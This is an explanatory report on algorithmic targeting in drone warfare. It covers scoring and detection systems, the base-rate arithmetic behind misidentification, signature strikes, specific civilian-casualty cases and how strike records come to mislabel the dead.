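# Algorithmic targeting in drone warfare: training data, misidentified civilians and accountability

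## How does data lead to a drone strike?

Algorithmic targeting is the use of software to suggest whom or what an armed force should attack. In drone warfare, the attack comes from an uncrewed aircraft whose operators may be in another country. Operators and analysts know the people they strike mostly through data such as video from the aircraft, phone records, satellite images and informants' reports. Sensors now gather more data than analysts can review, so armed forces have turned to decision support systems, which are programs that process data and suggest targets or actions while a person formally decides.

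Some of these programs learn from examples labelled by analysts, and those labels can be wrong. If an armed force kills a farmer and records him as a fighter, a program trained on that record may classify other farmers as fighters, and testing the program against the same record may not reveal the mistake. Whether this could happen in practice depends on how a strike comes about, what the software does in that process and what staff record afterwards.

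### From collection to the record

The United States has published its targeting procedure. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine common to the US services, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. The procedure has six phases, which may overlap: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. Practice can depart from this procedure.

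Data collection feeds all six. Drones record video, satellites take photographs, informants send reports, and intelligence agencies gather phone metadata, the record of which phone contacted which, when and from where. Analysts often follow a person by a selector, meaning a phone number or device identifier, but this is an unreliable way to track someone. Human Rights Watch, in a review of the Israeli military's digital tools in Gaza, notes that people in a war zone may suddenly change numbers or devices. It adds that neither cell-tower triangulation nor a phone's GPS data is accurate enough alone for a precision attack.

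When analysts think they have found a target, someone proposes, or "nominates", it before any strike is approved. Staff then open an electronic target folder in a central repository. The folder is a set of linked web pages that hold the intelligence, planning and legal material on that target.

A proposed target can go through two checks, vetting and validation. Vetting is an outside check, in which intelligence agencies review whether the target is what its nominators think it is. The commander may skip it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity, and reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use. The commander may still attack if the agencies' answer is unfavourable. Validation applies to every candidate target. A board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance,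 the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's directives on when and against whom it may use force. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

Before a target is approved, trained staff estimate how many civilians the attack might kill or injure and what property it might damage. The commander weighs that estimate with other considerations, and the most sensitive cases go to the secretary of defense or the president. Approved targets go on a prioritised list.

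All this describes deliberate targeting, which can be done slowly. A faster process, called dynamic targeting, is used for targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means locating the target precisely and positively identifying it from observed characteristics. Armed drones suit this process well. The Joint Chiefs note that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons can perform every step itself, with a much shorter approval process, and that analysts may know less about such targets before the attack.

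Damage assessment follows the strike. The first assessment confirms the weapon's impact and gives an initial estimate of the damage. It can establish that the missile hit the car the crew aimed at, but video of the wreck may not show whether the right man was inside.

After a strike, the mission reports, damage assessment and target folder remain as a record. If the identification was wrong, someone has to go back and correct that record, and there are now fewer of the American staff best placed to help. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon report describes how the department's civilian-protection centre lost most of its employees and abandoned a database of records. Over the same period, the centre was building an AI assistant meant to speed up its work.

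### Three kinds of targeting software

In targeting, it helps to separate software that scores people, software that detects objects in images, and platforms that merge many sources into lists or alerts. Public debate tends to call all of these "AI". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Stop Saying "AI"* because a criticism that is true of one military system may not be true of another.

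Scoring models use data about people's lives, such as call patterns, social media connections and changes of address, to give each person a score that estimates how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Israel's Lavender, by most accounts, is such a model, and so was SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that analysed Pakistani phone metadata. Officers choose the score above which a person counts as a possible target. The typical error is to treat innocent behaviour as suspicious. Human Rights Watch infers from a book by an Israeli intelligence commander that frequent changes of phone or address can raise a score. But people fleeing bombing also change phones and addresses.

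Computer vision software detects objects in video or still images. It draws a box around each one, assigns it a category such as "truck" or "person", and usually gives a confidence score. The Pentagon's Project Maven began with this task. A detector can mistake one object for another, especially in scenes unlike those it was trained on. It also has a narrower task than a scoring model. It can detect a man on a roof, but his outline doesn't establish whether he is a lawful target. People have to judge that from other intelligence or, in a signature strike, from behaviour they associate with militants.

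Fusion platforms combine the outputs of many sensors and other programs. MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines satellite, radar and acoustic data, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Palantir says it alerts operators when conditions they set are met, and answers questions in plain English. Israel's Gospel draws on drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to produce a list of buildings and other structures to attack. Errors in any of a fusion platform's sources can carry over into its results. A single entry on a list may combine a doubtful score with a doubtful detection, with little to show the analyst that either is doubtful.

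Some tools don't need elaborate learning. "Where's Daddy?", another Israeli system, tracks the phone locations of people the military has already marked and alerts operators when one of them enters a particular place, reportedly often the family home. If someone was marked by mistake, the system cannot correct the error and only helps the military act on it.

### Labels, errors and rare targets

In an invented example of how a scoring model learns, analysts want to use phone records to find fighters in a district. They take 1,000 phones whose owners they have already investigated and label each one "enemy" or "not enemy". These labelled phones are the training data. The software searches them for patterns that separate the two groups, perhaps night-time calls and new SIM cards, and then scores phones that nobody has investigated.

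Suppose the district has 100,000 phones, one per person, and 100 belong to fighters. The base rate, the share of real targets in the population searched, is 0.1 per cent. The model fails to flag 20 of the 100 fighters, so its miss rate is 20 per cent. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other people, which is its false alarm rate.

The model also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 other people, or 999 people. With the 80 fighters it caught, that makes 1,079 flags. Precision, the share of flagged people who are targets, is therefore about 7 per cent, so roughly 93 in 100 flags are of the wrong person.

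| Search | People searched | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district, 1% false alarms | 100,000 | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| Whole district, 0.1% false alarms | 100,000 | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Around a known camp, 1% false alarms | 1,000 | 80 | 9 | 90% |

The last row assumes the same model and the same 100 fighters among only 1,000 people. The software has not improved; the base rate has risen to 10 per cent. In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*,

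precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*).

To reach 90 per cent precision across the whole district with the same miss rate, the model could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000. Officers can lower the false alarm rate by raising the score at which the model flags someone, but they will usually miss more fighters.

*How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, a Just Security essay on the SKYNET disclosures, says the analysis that produces these flags is much more likely to be one of several sources for human decisions than to select targets alone. A list with 7 per cent precision can still be a useful set of leads if investigators check each name against independent evidence. But the check has to be very good. If reviewers keep all 80 fighters and remove nine in ten of the false flags, about 100 innocent people remain, and they make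 up more than half of the list.

Measuring these rates also requires knowing who the fighters really are, which is given in the invented district. A real tester has to rely on labels, and if some are wrong (label noise), the measured rates can be wrong too.

### What the law requires

The principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military objectives. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the principle in detail. Civilians are immune from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 50, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. The protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

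Just Security's essay argues that being a "terrorist" or belonging to a suspect network, the kind of result SKYNET produced, is not in itself a sufficient basis for attack, because direct participation depends largely on what a person does. Metadata mostly reveals whom a person knows and where their phone has been, so scoring people from it fits awkwardly with this test. The same essay finds no legal reason to treat such analysis as inherently different from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong. What matters is how much weight decision-makers give it and what other evidence they have.

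By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Both are still bound by customary law, which comes from general practice that states accept as law, but governments and lawyers dispute whether it includes the doubt rule.

The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, as *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) recounts. The department reversed that position in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, called this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.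 A commander needs an honest and genuine belief, not speculation, and being a male of military age is not enough without further information. Yet the revised text sets no fixed standard of proof, and it permits a commander to attack in good faith despite "some doubt".

Some military lawyers think the change went too far. One argues in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* that doubt almost always exists in targeting and that nobody can tell a commander how much certainty overcomes the presumption. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose reading of humanitarian law carries wide authority, also accepts that an attack may be lawful despite some doubt. Because many states objected to a strict rule, it concluded that doubt calls for a careful assessment of whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack". It also found that states had hardly addressed how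 to treat doubt in conflicts within a single country or against armed groups.

So the law sets no percentage, but it does make clear that precision is the model's most important figure for a commander with a flagged person on the screen. A supplier could truthfully advertise a 1 per cent false alarm rate for the hypothetical model even if 93 of every 100 people it flagged were innocent. It is hard to see how a commander with nothing but that flag could form the honest belief required even under the more permissive American text.

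People also have to apply the presumption. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had removed senior military lawyers and abolished "civilian environment teams", one of several mechanisms for limiting civilian harm. The organisation still planned to assess whether these changes unlawfully raise the risk to civilians.

American doctrine already expects one operation to inform another. In a variant of the cycle for selected targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list three steps after find, fix and finish: exploit, analyse and disseminate. Staff study what the operation yielded and share it. A developer could turn the same material into training data. Each dead person whom the force counted as an enemy would then be an example of what an enemy looks like. No known public document shows a military training a targeting system on strike outcomes that it knew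 to be wrong. But a military could train a system on wrong outcomes without knowing it if nobody corrected the strike records, and those errors could then influence the choice of later targets.

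## What is a signature strike?

A signature strike targets people whose names are unknown, on the grounds that their behaviour fits a pattern linked to militants. Analysts can look for that pattern by watching people, much as a scoring model looks for it in phone records. A personality strike targets someone already identified, such as Anwar al-Awlaki, the American-born cleric whom the United States killed in Yemen in 2011.

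The line between personality strikes and signature strikes is less firm than the names suggest. In September 2010, NATO-led forces bombed a convoy in the Afghan province of Takhar to kill Muhammad Amin, a Taliban official. The blog Geographical Imaginations (2012) reports researcher Kate Clark's finding that they instead killed Zabet Amanullah, an election agent, and nine other campaign workers, though NATO insisted it had hit the right man. "We were not tracking the names," a source told Clark, "we were targeting the telephones," so this was a personality strike only in the sense that someone had attached a name to a phone.

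### How the practice spread

Micah Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* traces the practice to 3 November 2002, when a CIA drone in Yemen destroyed a car carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner in the al-Qaeda cell that bombed the USS Cole. By the usual definition this was a personality strike, since an intelligence analyst had recognised al-Harithi's voice on an intercepted call. But the CIA did not know who else was in the car, and one passenger turned out to be an American citizen.

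A clearer starting point is early 2008, when the Bush administration relaxed its rules for Pakistan's tribal areas. Operators had previously needed to confirm a suspected leader's identity before attacking, but now they could strike convoys that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, provided they judged the risk to civilians low. That summer the threshold fell again, to what one official called a "reasonable man" standard.

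Barack Obama reportedly objected when the CIA's deputy director first explained signature strikes to him, but he let them continue in Pakistan. In April 2012 he approved them for Yemen too, according to Common Dreams (2012), which drew on newspaper accounts citing unnamed officials. The CIA also renamed the practice "terrorist attack disruption strikes". When Zenko wrote, a decade after the al-Harithi strike, no official had yet defended the practice on the record.

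Signature strikes probably made up most of the campaign. In an abstract published in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller cites a Reuters report on the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010. Only 8 per cent were senior or mid-level figures whose names the attackers could have known beforehand. The case for killing the other 92 per cent therefore rested mostly on what they appeared to be doing, though this doesn't mean they were civilians.

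### The reported signatures

The US government has never published its signatures. ProPublica compiled a list from press reports, which mostly relied on anonymous officials. For Pakistan, the list included training camps, large groups of armed men, people assembling a car bomb, travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, and "consorting with known militants". Two former officials spoke openly about them. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, described armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, gave the much looser definition of a male between 20 and 40.

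Officials said that the rules for Yemen were stricter and that they looked for an al-Qaeda leader or a plot against Americans. Outside experts thought some strikes there had still hit local militants.

Heller found at least 14 signatures in such reports. For each he asked whether the behaviour, if it really occurred, would make a person a lawful target, and whether the attackers had enough evidence that it occurred. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both is yes. His sorting under the law of war concerns the behaviour alone:

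| Heller's verdict | Reported signature |
|---|---|
| Adequate | Planning attacks; transporting weapons; handling explosives; an al-Qaeda compound; an al-Qaeda training camp |
| Inadequate | Men of military age in an area of known terrorist activity; consorting with known militants; armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls; a "suspicious" compound in such an area |
| Possibly adequate | Armed men travelling towards a conflict; operating a training camp; training to join al-Qaeda; "facilitating" terrorism; rest areas |

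Heller accepts that signature because weapons and the trucks that carry them are military objectives in themselves. In a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he said that being armed is not enough alone, because nearly all men in Yemen are armed. Whether "facilitating" is enough depends on the act. Bringing ammunition to fighters during a battle is direct participation in hostilities, but giving them food or lodging is not.

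Some lawyers would draw the boundary elsewhere. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance treats transporting weapons as indirect participation unless it is an integral part of a specific operation. In detention cases, American courts asked instead whether a person took orders within the group, and a test like that could cover a cook.

Heller's question about evidence is harder for outsiders to answer because the government kept both the signatures and the intelligence secret. He doubted that the evidence was usually good. Confirming that someone belongs to an armed group takes long tracking, intercepted calls and informants, and he thought agencies were unlikely to make that effort for the low-level men whom most signature strikes killed. Crews can also misread what they see. Before a 2010 attack in the Afghan province of Uruzgan that killed at least 23 people, a drone crew mistook cylindrical objects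 for rifles and treated prayer as a sign that the people were Taliban.

Even a strike that passes both tests may be unlawful outside an armed conflict, where human rights law governs killing. Heller concluded that most signature strikes permitted by the law of war would violate human rights law.

### From behaviour to identity

A signature usually starts from an observation about militants, such as that most of them carry rifles. To justify a strike, analysts need the converse, that most people who carry rifles are militants, which can be badly wrong even when the original observation is true.

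In a hypothetical rural district, 100 of the 10,000 adult men are militants. Ninety-five per cent of the militants carry a rifle, and so do 60 per cent of the other men, to guard their homes and flocks. An analyst who treats a rifle as the signature would correctly flag 95 militants and wrongly flag 5,940 other men. Precision, the share of flagged men who are militants, would be 1.6 per cent, hardly better than the 1 per cent expected from picking men at random.

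| Behaviour seen | Militants who do it | Other men who do it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rifle | 95 of 100 | 5,940 of 9,900 | 1.6% |
| Riding in a truck with other armed men | 40 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 7.5% |
| Assembling a bomb | 10 of 100 | 1 of 9,900 | 91% |

What matters is how much more common the behaviour is among militants than among everyone else. In terms of odds,

odds that a flagged man is a militant = odds before the observation × (share of militants who do it / share of others who do it).

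The ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6, for the rifle, 8 for the truck and about 1,000 for the bomb. Heller judged the signatures on legal grounds, but most of those he accepts are things that very few civilians do. Few militants do them in view of a drone either. In the table, the bomb signature misses 90 of the 100 militants, so commanders have a strong temptation to use a looser one.

As with the phones, precision is higher near a known camp. If half the men on the road out of the camp are militants, the truck signature's precision rises to 89 per cent, so Blair's pickup trucks might be a reasonable target there and a terrible one near a market. But "half" is itself an intelligence estimate, and the video would look the same if it were wrong. If the true share on that road is 10 per cent, precision drops to 47 per cent.

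### Datta Khel, Rad`a and the hostages

On 17 March 2011, missiles from a US drone hit a jirga, a traditional meeting to settle disputes, at Datta Khel in North Waziristan, Pakistan. The men had met to discuss payment for mining rights at a chromite mine. The research group Forensic Architecture says that they were sitting in two adjacent circles in an open field and that the strike immediately killed at least 43 civilians.

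US officials gave the Associated Press a different account, which Emptywheel (2012) quotes. They said that the group was heavily armed, that some members had al-Qaeda connections, and that all had "acted in a manner consistent with" militants linked to al-Qaeda. Villagers and Pakistani officials told the agency that the dead were four Taliban fighters and 38 other people. First reports, collected by the Long War Journal's *US Predators strike again in al Qaeda stronghold of Datta Khel* (2011), named a militant commander's lieutenant among the dead.

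Both sides could therefore be right that militants attended, but by the villagers' count, fewer than one in ten of the dead were fighters. Brigadier Abdullah Dogar, the Pakistani commander in the area, said the army had known about the meeting ten days ahead, according to an incident file from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Armed elders and a few Taliban sitting together may well resemble a militant gathering from the air, but an outsider who knew about the mine would have interpreted the scene differently.

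On 12 December 2013, a US drone fired four missiles at a convoy of 11 cars and pickup trucks near Rad`a, Yemen. The attack is often cited as a signature strike, but it is uncertain whether it was one. Human Rights Watch's *A Wedding That Became a Funeral* (2014) reports that it killed at least 12 men and wounded at least 15 people. Witnesses and relatives said the convoy was a wedding procession, and the bride was among the injured.

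According to Mother Jones' *New Report Suggests Wedding Procession Drone Strike May Have Violated Laws* (2014), anonymous officials said the target was Shawqi al-Badani, an al-Qaeda leader. If so, this was a personality strike, and the question is how the attackers classified everyone travelling with him. Human Rights Watch accepted that al-Qaeda members might have been in the convoy but found evidence that some, if not all, of the casualties were civilians. US officials maintained that only al-Qaeda members had died. They refused to release two internal investigations, according to PBS's *U.S. drone strike may have killed up to a dozen civilians* (2014).

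In January 2015, a strike on a compound near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein, an American aid contractor, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker. Obama disclosed their deaths that April and took responsibility. The White House said the operation had targeted an al-Qaeda compound, not a named person, after hundreds of hours of surveillance. The signature was apparently correct, since al-Qaeda was using the compound, but an analyst watching people come and go can learn little about prisoners who never step outside.

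### Why use them at all?

Militants wear no uniforms and hide their names. The law of war does not require an attacker to know a target's name, and soldiers in ordinary battles almost never do. A rule that required names would protect a group of fighters on their way to an ambush just because nobody had identified them. Strikes in Pakistan also had an immediate military purpose. Obama defended strikes on forces that were massing to attack coalition troops across the border in Afghanistan. Officials told reporters that they relied on days of surveillance and that seemingly minor figures could be important to an organisation.

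Defenders of signature strikes can also point to results. A US official said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes. In 2015 a signature strike in Yemen killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, al-Qaeda's second-in-command. The CIA had not known he was there, according to News Sniffer's *CIA didn’t know strike would hit al-Qaeda leader*.

But these are counts of successes, and precision also depends on how many other people died. The official tolls cannot provide that number if, as reported, the administration counted unidentified men killed in a strike zone as combatants by default. In an essay for the journal *Global-e*, Englund adds the diplomatic problem that the tactic makes it hard for the United States to argue that it strictly follows international law. The defence is convincing for a few narrow signatures backed by good intelligence, but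 nobody outside government can tell how many strikes met that description without seeing the signatures and the evidence.

### Who may be struck, from 2013 to now

In May 2013, seven months before the wedding convoy strike, Obama announced tighter rules for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities" (roughly, recognised war zones). The rules required "near certainty" that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. According to The Intercept, a target also had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans.

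These limits were presidential policy, so an administration could lift them. In 2016, officials declared the Libyan city of Surt an area of active hostilities. The military then carried out 420 air strikes there within months, exempt from the 2013 rules, as Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8* describes.

Donald Trump replaced Obama's rules in 2017 with the Principles, Standards, and Procedures, which reportedly dropped the imminent-threat requirement and allowed strikes on lower-level fighters. Joe Biden tightened the rules again in October 2022. His memorandum required the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants outside conventional war zones and near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, according to Kokotakis (2023).

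Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and reinstated his first-term rules, as the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then signed a directive that eased oversight and widened the range of targets beyond senior leaders. The Hill reported his confirmation in *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes*.

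Even the strictest of these standards, near certainty that no civilians are present, depends on who counts as a civilian. Analysts who have already classified every man in a convoy as a militant can be nearly certain that the strike will harm no civilians, even if all of the men are civilians.

### The boat strikes

Since September 2025 the US military has also used drones and crewed aircraft to attack boats that it says carry drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The attack on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd disclosed, and the Associated Press put the total death toll at 246 or more, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). Southern Command, which runs the campaign, called the six people killed in that attack "narco-terrorists" but did not name them. It said the boat was on an established trafficking route and cited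 "confirmed intelligence" that it did not release.

After the first strike, Trump said the dead had been "positively identified" as members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. But seven government officials told The Intercept that the military had admitted to Congress in classified briefings that it does not know exactly whom it is killing. Representative Sara Jacobs, who attended a briefing in October 2025, said the Pentagon did not think it needed to identify individuals before attacking. It needed only a connection to a targeted gang, which could be "as much as three hops away", as quoted in The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*. If everyone has 50 contacts and no contacts are shared, more than 100,000 people are within three hops of one gang member.

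The written order is reportedly a little more specific. According to a *Washington Post* report cited by Responsible Statecraft, it requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard belong to, or are affiliated with, a drug trafficking organisation. Senator Tim Kaine has said that targeting staff use three criteria, which he may not disclose, and that evidence of narcotics on the boat is not among them. Because the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell how closely these attacks match the older signature strikes, but they share the central feature of killing unnamed people based on a presumed affiliation.

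The White House justifies the attacks as self-defence against groups it has designated as terrorists. Legal scholars writing in Just Security reject this, arguing that there is no armed conflict with the cartels and that even the law of war would provide no basis for targeting the people on board.

Isacson and Walsh, in *Killing Spree*, a 2026 report for the advocacy group WOLA, think it highly probable that some or most of the dead were passengers, migrants, trafficking victims, fishermen or poor couriers. They also describe the alternative still used in the same waters, in which Coast Guard crews stop a suspect boat, search it and arrest the people aboard. Secretary of State Marco Rubio says this fails to deter cartels because they expect to lose some cargo. But a search shows whether the suspicion was right, while a missile destroys most of the evidence and leaves the military's description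 of the dead as the main record.

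## How does a death come to be recorded as a confirmed hit?

A confirmed hit is a strike that the attacking force has recorded as hitting a valid target, whether or not it did. Video of the wreckage may be enough to confirm a hit on a bridge, but when the target is a person, analysts have to establish that he was there and that he died, and someone has to decide how to classify everyone who died with him. This is all part of damage assessment, which a force with no troops nearby has to do mostly from the air.

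### What the camera shows

After the explosion, the crew keeps filming. As the smoke clears, they look for bodies, people running away and people coming to help.

The military often has little video of a strike's aftermath. In 2021 the reporter Azmat Khan analysed Pentagon files on strikes in Iraq and Syria for *The New York Times*, in work the Pulitzer Prizes republished as *Finalist*. She found that the video recorded after a strike often lasted only seconds or minutes. Rescuers tended to wait longer than that before approaching because they feared a second strike, so the footage ended before anyone carried out the dead. Sometimes there was no footage. One imagery analyst told her anonymously that superiors would often have the cameras pointed elsewhere when they knew they had hit a bad target.

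People the camera misses before a strike usually go unseen afterwards too. In June 2016, a strike on a fighter riding a motorcycle near Mosul University killed five civilians and wounded four. One of the dead had been standing at a fruit stall under a tarpaulin. The military reported two injured civilians, both of whom had appeared in the video taken before the strike.

If a crew mistakes civilians for fighters, even good footage won't correct the record, because the bodies look like the result the crew expected. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) describe an example in *Rethinking the Drone War*. In July 2008, US airstrikes in Deh Bala, Afghanistan, hit a group that the military took for fighters, and a spokesman said the strikes had harmed only combatants. The dead were villagers walking to a wedding. The military acknowledged this only after local people had found and identified the bodies.

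After several such cases, American forces in Afghanistan began inspecting strike sites on foot when they could, and these checks were far less likely to miss dead civilians. Far fewer Americans were on the ground in Pakistan to do this. Lewis and Vavrichek conclude that the United States probably did not know the true extent of the civilian harm from its drone campaign there.

### Confirming a name

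The US military calls a strike or raid a jackpot if it killed or captured the specific person sought. To confirm a jackpot, analysts monitor phones and contact informants, which can take days. Neither method is fully reliable, according to an anonymous intelligence source quoted in The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*. If a phone falls silent, its owner may be dead, but he may also have lost it or thrown it away, and an informant may be repeating a rumour.

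The same source leaked classified slides that document one strike from request to result. On 30 October 2012, US Central Command drew up a request to kill Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander in Afghanistan's Kunar province. The request set conditions, including a match with intercepted signals, continuous video of the target and visual identification within 24 hours of the strike. A bar marked "Confidence Level" showed a rating between nine and ten out of ten.

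Less than a week later, a Reaper drone filmed a man in a robe and white cap at a compound where Munib was known to sleep. Analysts matched him to a signal linked to Munib, and the crew fired. The task force then watched people collect the remains. Its summary recorded one EKIA (enemy killed in action) but listed the jackpot as "pending", which means the task force had counted the dead man as an enemy before confirming who he was.

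On 9 November, five days after the drone strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib in an operation the day before. The slides don't mention Afghan forces. NATO may have given a misleading account of the drone strike, or the drone may have killed someone else and a later raid found Munib, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

Even an announced death may not have happened. In April 2016 the military reported that it had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for the Islamic State (ISIS), in a house in Mosul. Months later he turned up alive, under arrest after crossing into Turkey. The Pentagon counted four civilians killed in the strike. That record came under scrutiny because a well-known man reappeared, but no reappearance can expose the mistake when the military kills an unnamed man and wrongly lists him as an enemy.

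### Operation Haymaker

Munib was one target of Operation Haymaker, a US special operations campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Kunar and neighbouring Nuristan. From January 2012 to February 2013 its airstrikes killed 219 people, according to a chart in the leaked slides. There were about 35 jackpots, though The Intercept gives that figure once as a maximum and once as a minimum. If the 219 include the jackpots, about 184 of the dead, or 84 per cent, were not the people the missions were meant to find.

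Another slide compares raids with airstrikes over five months in 2012:

| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| People captured | 61 | – |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| Success rate on the slide | 48% | 70% |

It isn't clear whether the 155 dead include the 19 jackpots. Either way, nearly nine in ten people killed in airstrikes during those months were not the intended targets. The success rate appears to be jackpots divided by missions. By that measure, a strike that kills its target and ten other people is as successful as one that kills only its target. Airstrikes also look better than raids by that measure.

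The slides record the other dead as EKIA. The military describes a man or teenage boy who looks old enough to fight as a "military-age male". According to the source, the military counted a dead person as an enemy unless evidence proved that the person was not a military-age male, or was one but not an enemy combatant. "They label them EKIA," he said. He accepted that women and children might sometimes be counted this way too, but thought that the Haymaker dead were more likely groups of men or boys whom the target was believed to have joined.

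The slides support the totals, but the evidence for the labelling rule comes mainly from this one anonymous person. Other evidence partly supports his account. In 2012 *The New York Times* reported that officials used a similar default in the wider drone campaign. Lewis and Vavrichek found that the military in Afghanistan did at first count misidentified civilians as enemies, but that a later review recognised the error and reclassified the dead. They describe the reported rule as inconsistent with both military practice in Afghanistan and the legal presumption of civilian status. How often such reviews took place may explain the disagreement. If a strike hit a remote valley and nobody visited or complained afterwards, the first label could easily remain unchanged.

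The documents contain little information about who the 184 were, so on that evidence alone, anywhere from none to all of them could have been civilians. A Taliban commander's bodyguards, for example, would also be unintended targets, but an attacker could lawfully kill them. Other evidence suggests that some of the 184 were civilians. The United Nations reported that civilian casualties from drone strikes in Afghanistan tripled from 2012 to 2013, and that almost a third of the civilian deaths from aerial operations were in Kunar. US payment records for Kunar also cover 27 deaths between the 2011 and 2013 fiscal years, including at least four children, but do not link any of them to Haymaker.

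"Jackpot" also does not mean that the dead man belonged on the list. Early in the war, a business rival falsely denounced Haji Matin, a timber trader in Kunar, as a militant. American forces bombed his home and killed several of his relatives. If they had killed Matin, they would have hit their intended target, even though the accusation against him was false.

US Special Operations Command in Afghanistan declined to answer questions about Haymaker because the campaign remained classified. White House spokesman Josh Earnest did not address the figures directly but said that counterterrorism operations "go to great lengths to limit civilian casualties" and that Obama had tried to be as transparent as possible about them, according to AFP's *US downplays civilian drone deaths, secret files show* (2015).

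### Three ways for the record to be wrong

When a force aims at the wrong person or place, it can record the killing of someone who was not a lawful target as a confirmed hit. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) reconstructs such a case from Mosul. In September 2015, aircraft from the American-led coalition against ISIS destroyed the homes of two brothers, Basim and Mohannad Razzo, and killed four members of the family. The coalition posted a video of the strike online that day, with a caption calling the houses a car-bomb factory. The bombs had landed exactly where the coalition intended, but an informant had apparently passed on old information about a neighbouring compound and confused it with Basim's house.

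The record can also be wrong when a force kills a real target but counts the bystanders killed with him as enemies, as the Haymaker source alleged. The intelligence on the target may be sound in such cases, and only the people who died beside him are misclassified.

Finally, the military may reject a report of the error. In January 2017 a strike in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul hit a house that the military believed was a headquarters for foreign fighters. It killed 16 civilians. News of the deaths spread online, and the military opened a review. The reviewers saw no dead or injured civilians in the 82 seconds of footage they had. The chat log from the strike recorded one wounded man, supposedly an ISIS fighter. They judged the report of civilian deaths "noncredible". The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of inquiries from *The New York Times*.

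These errors can overlap. In July 2016 a special operations task force bombed what it took for three ISIS staging areas near Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, and reported 85 fighters killed. A military investigation later found that between seven and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. Khan visited in 2018 and documented more than 120 dead villagers, who had been sheltering in four houses. Residents told her there had been no sign of ISIS near any of the houses. If they were right, the task force had chosen the wrong target, and the investigation, which treated the dead civilians as bystanders, left most of the error uncorrected.

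Each kind of error in a strike file needs a different correction before the file can be used as an example of a real enemy. If the force attacked the wrong house, both the intelligence that led there and the recorded result are misleading. If it miscounted bystanders, relabeling them may be enough. A rejected complaint is in some ways the easiest to deal with because somebody has already flagged the case, but a user who sees only the strike record will not know that the complaint exists.

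### How far the counts differ

Official and independent counts differ partly because nobody knows whether some of the dead were civilians. Lewis and Vavrichek compared estimates for US drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2013. The New America Foundation, a US think tank, counted at least 258 civilian deaths and listed at least 198 other dead as "unknown". If they are counted as civilians, its minimum rises to 456, close to the 416 counted by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British media organisation. Pakistan's government confirmed at least 400 civilian deaths and thought another 200 probable. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in 2013 that yearly civilian deaths had typically been in single digits, even with Yemen included. At that rate, the total for the decade would be below 100.

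The New America Foundation and the Bureau relied heavily on news reports from a region that few reporters could enter, and Pakistani officials said their own figure was probably too low because of obstacles to investigating there. Khan and Gopal instead visited strike sites in three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had recently lost: the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of Mosul. They went to the site of every airstrike they could identify from the period of ISIS rule, 103 in all. At each they looked for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, interviewed witnesses, studied satellite images and checked claims with local officials.

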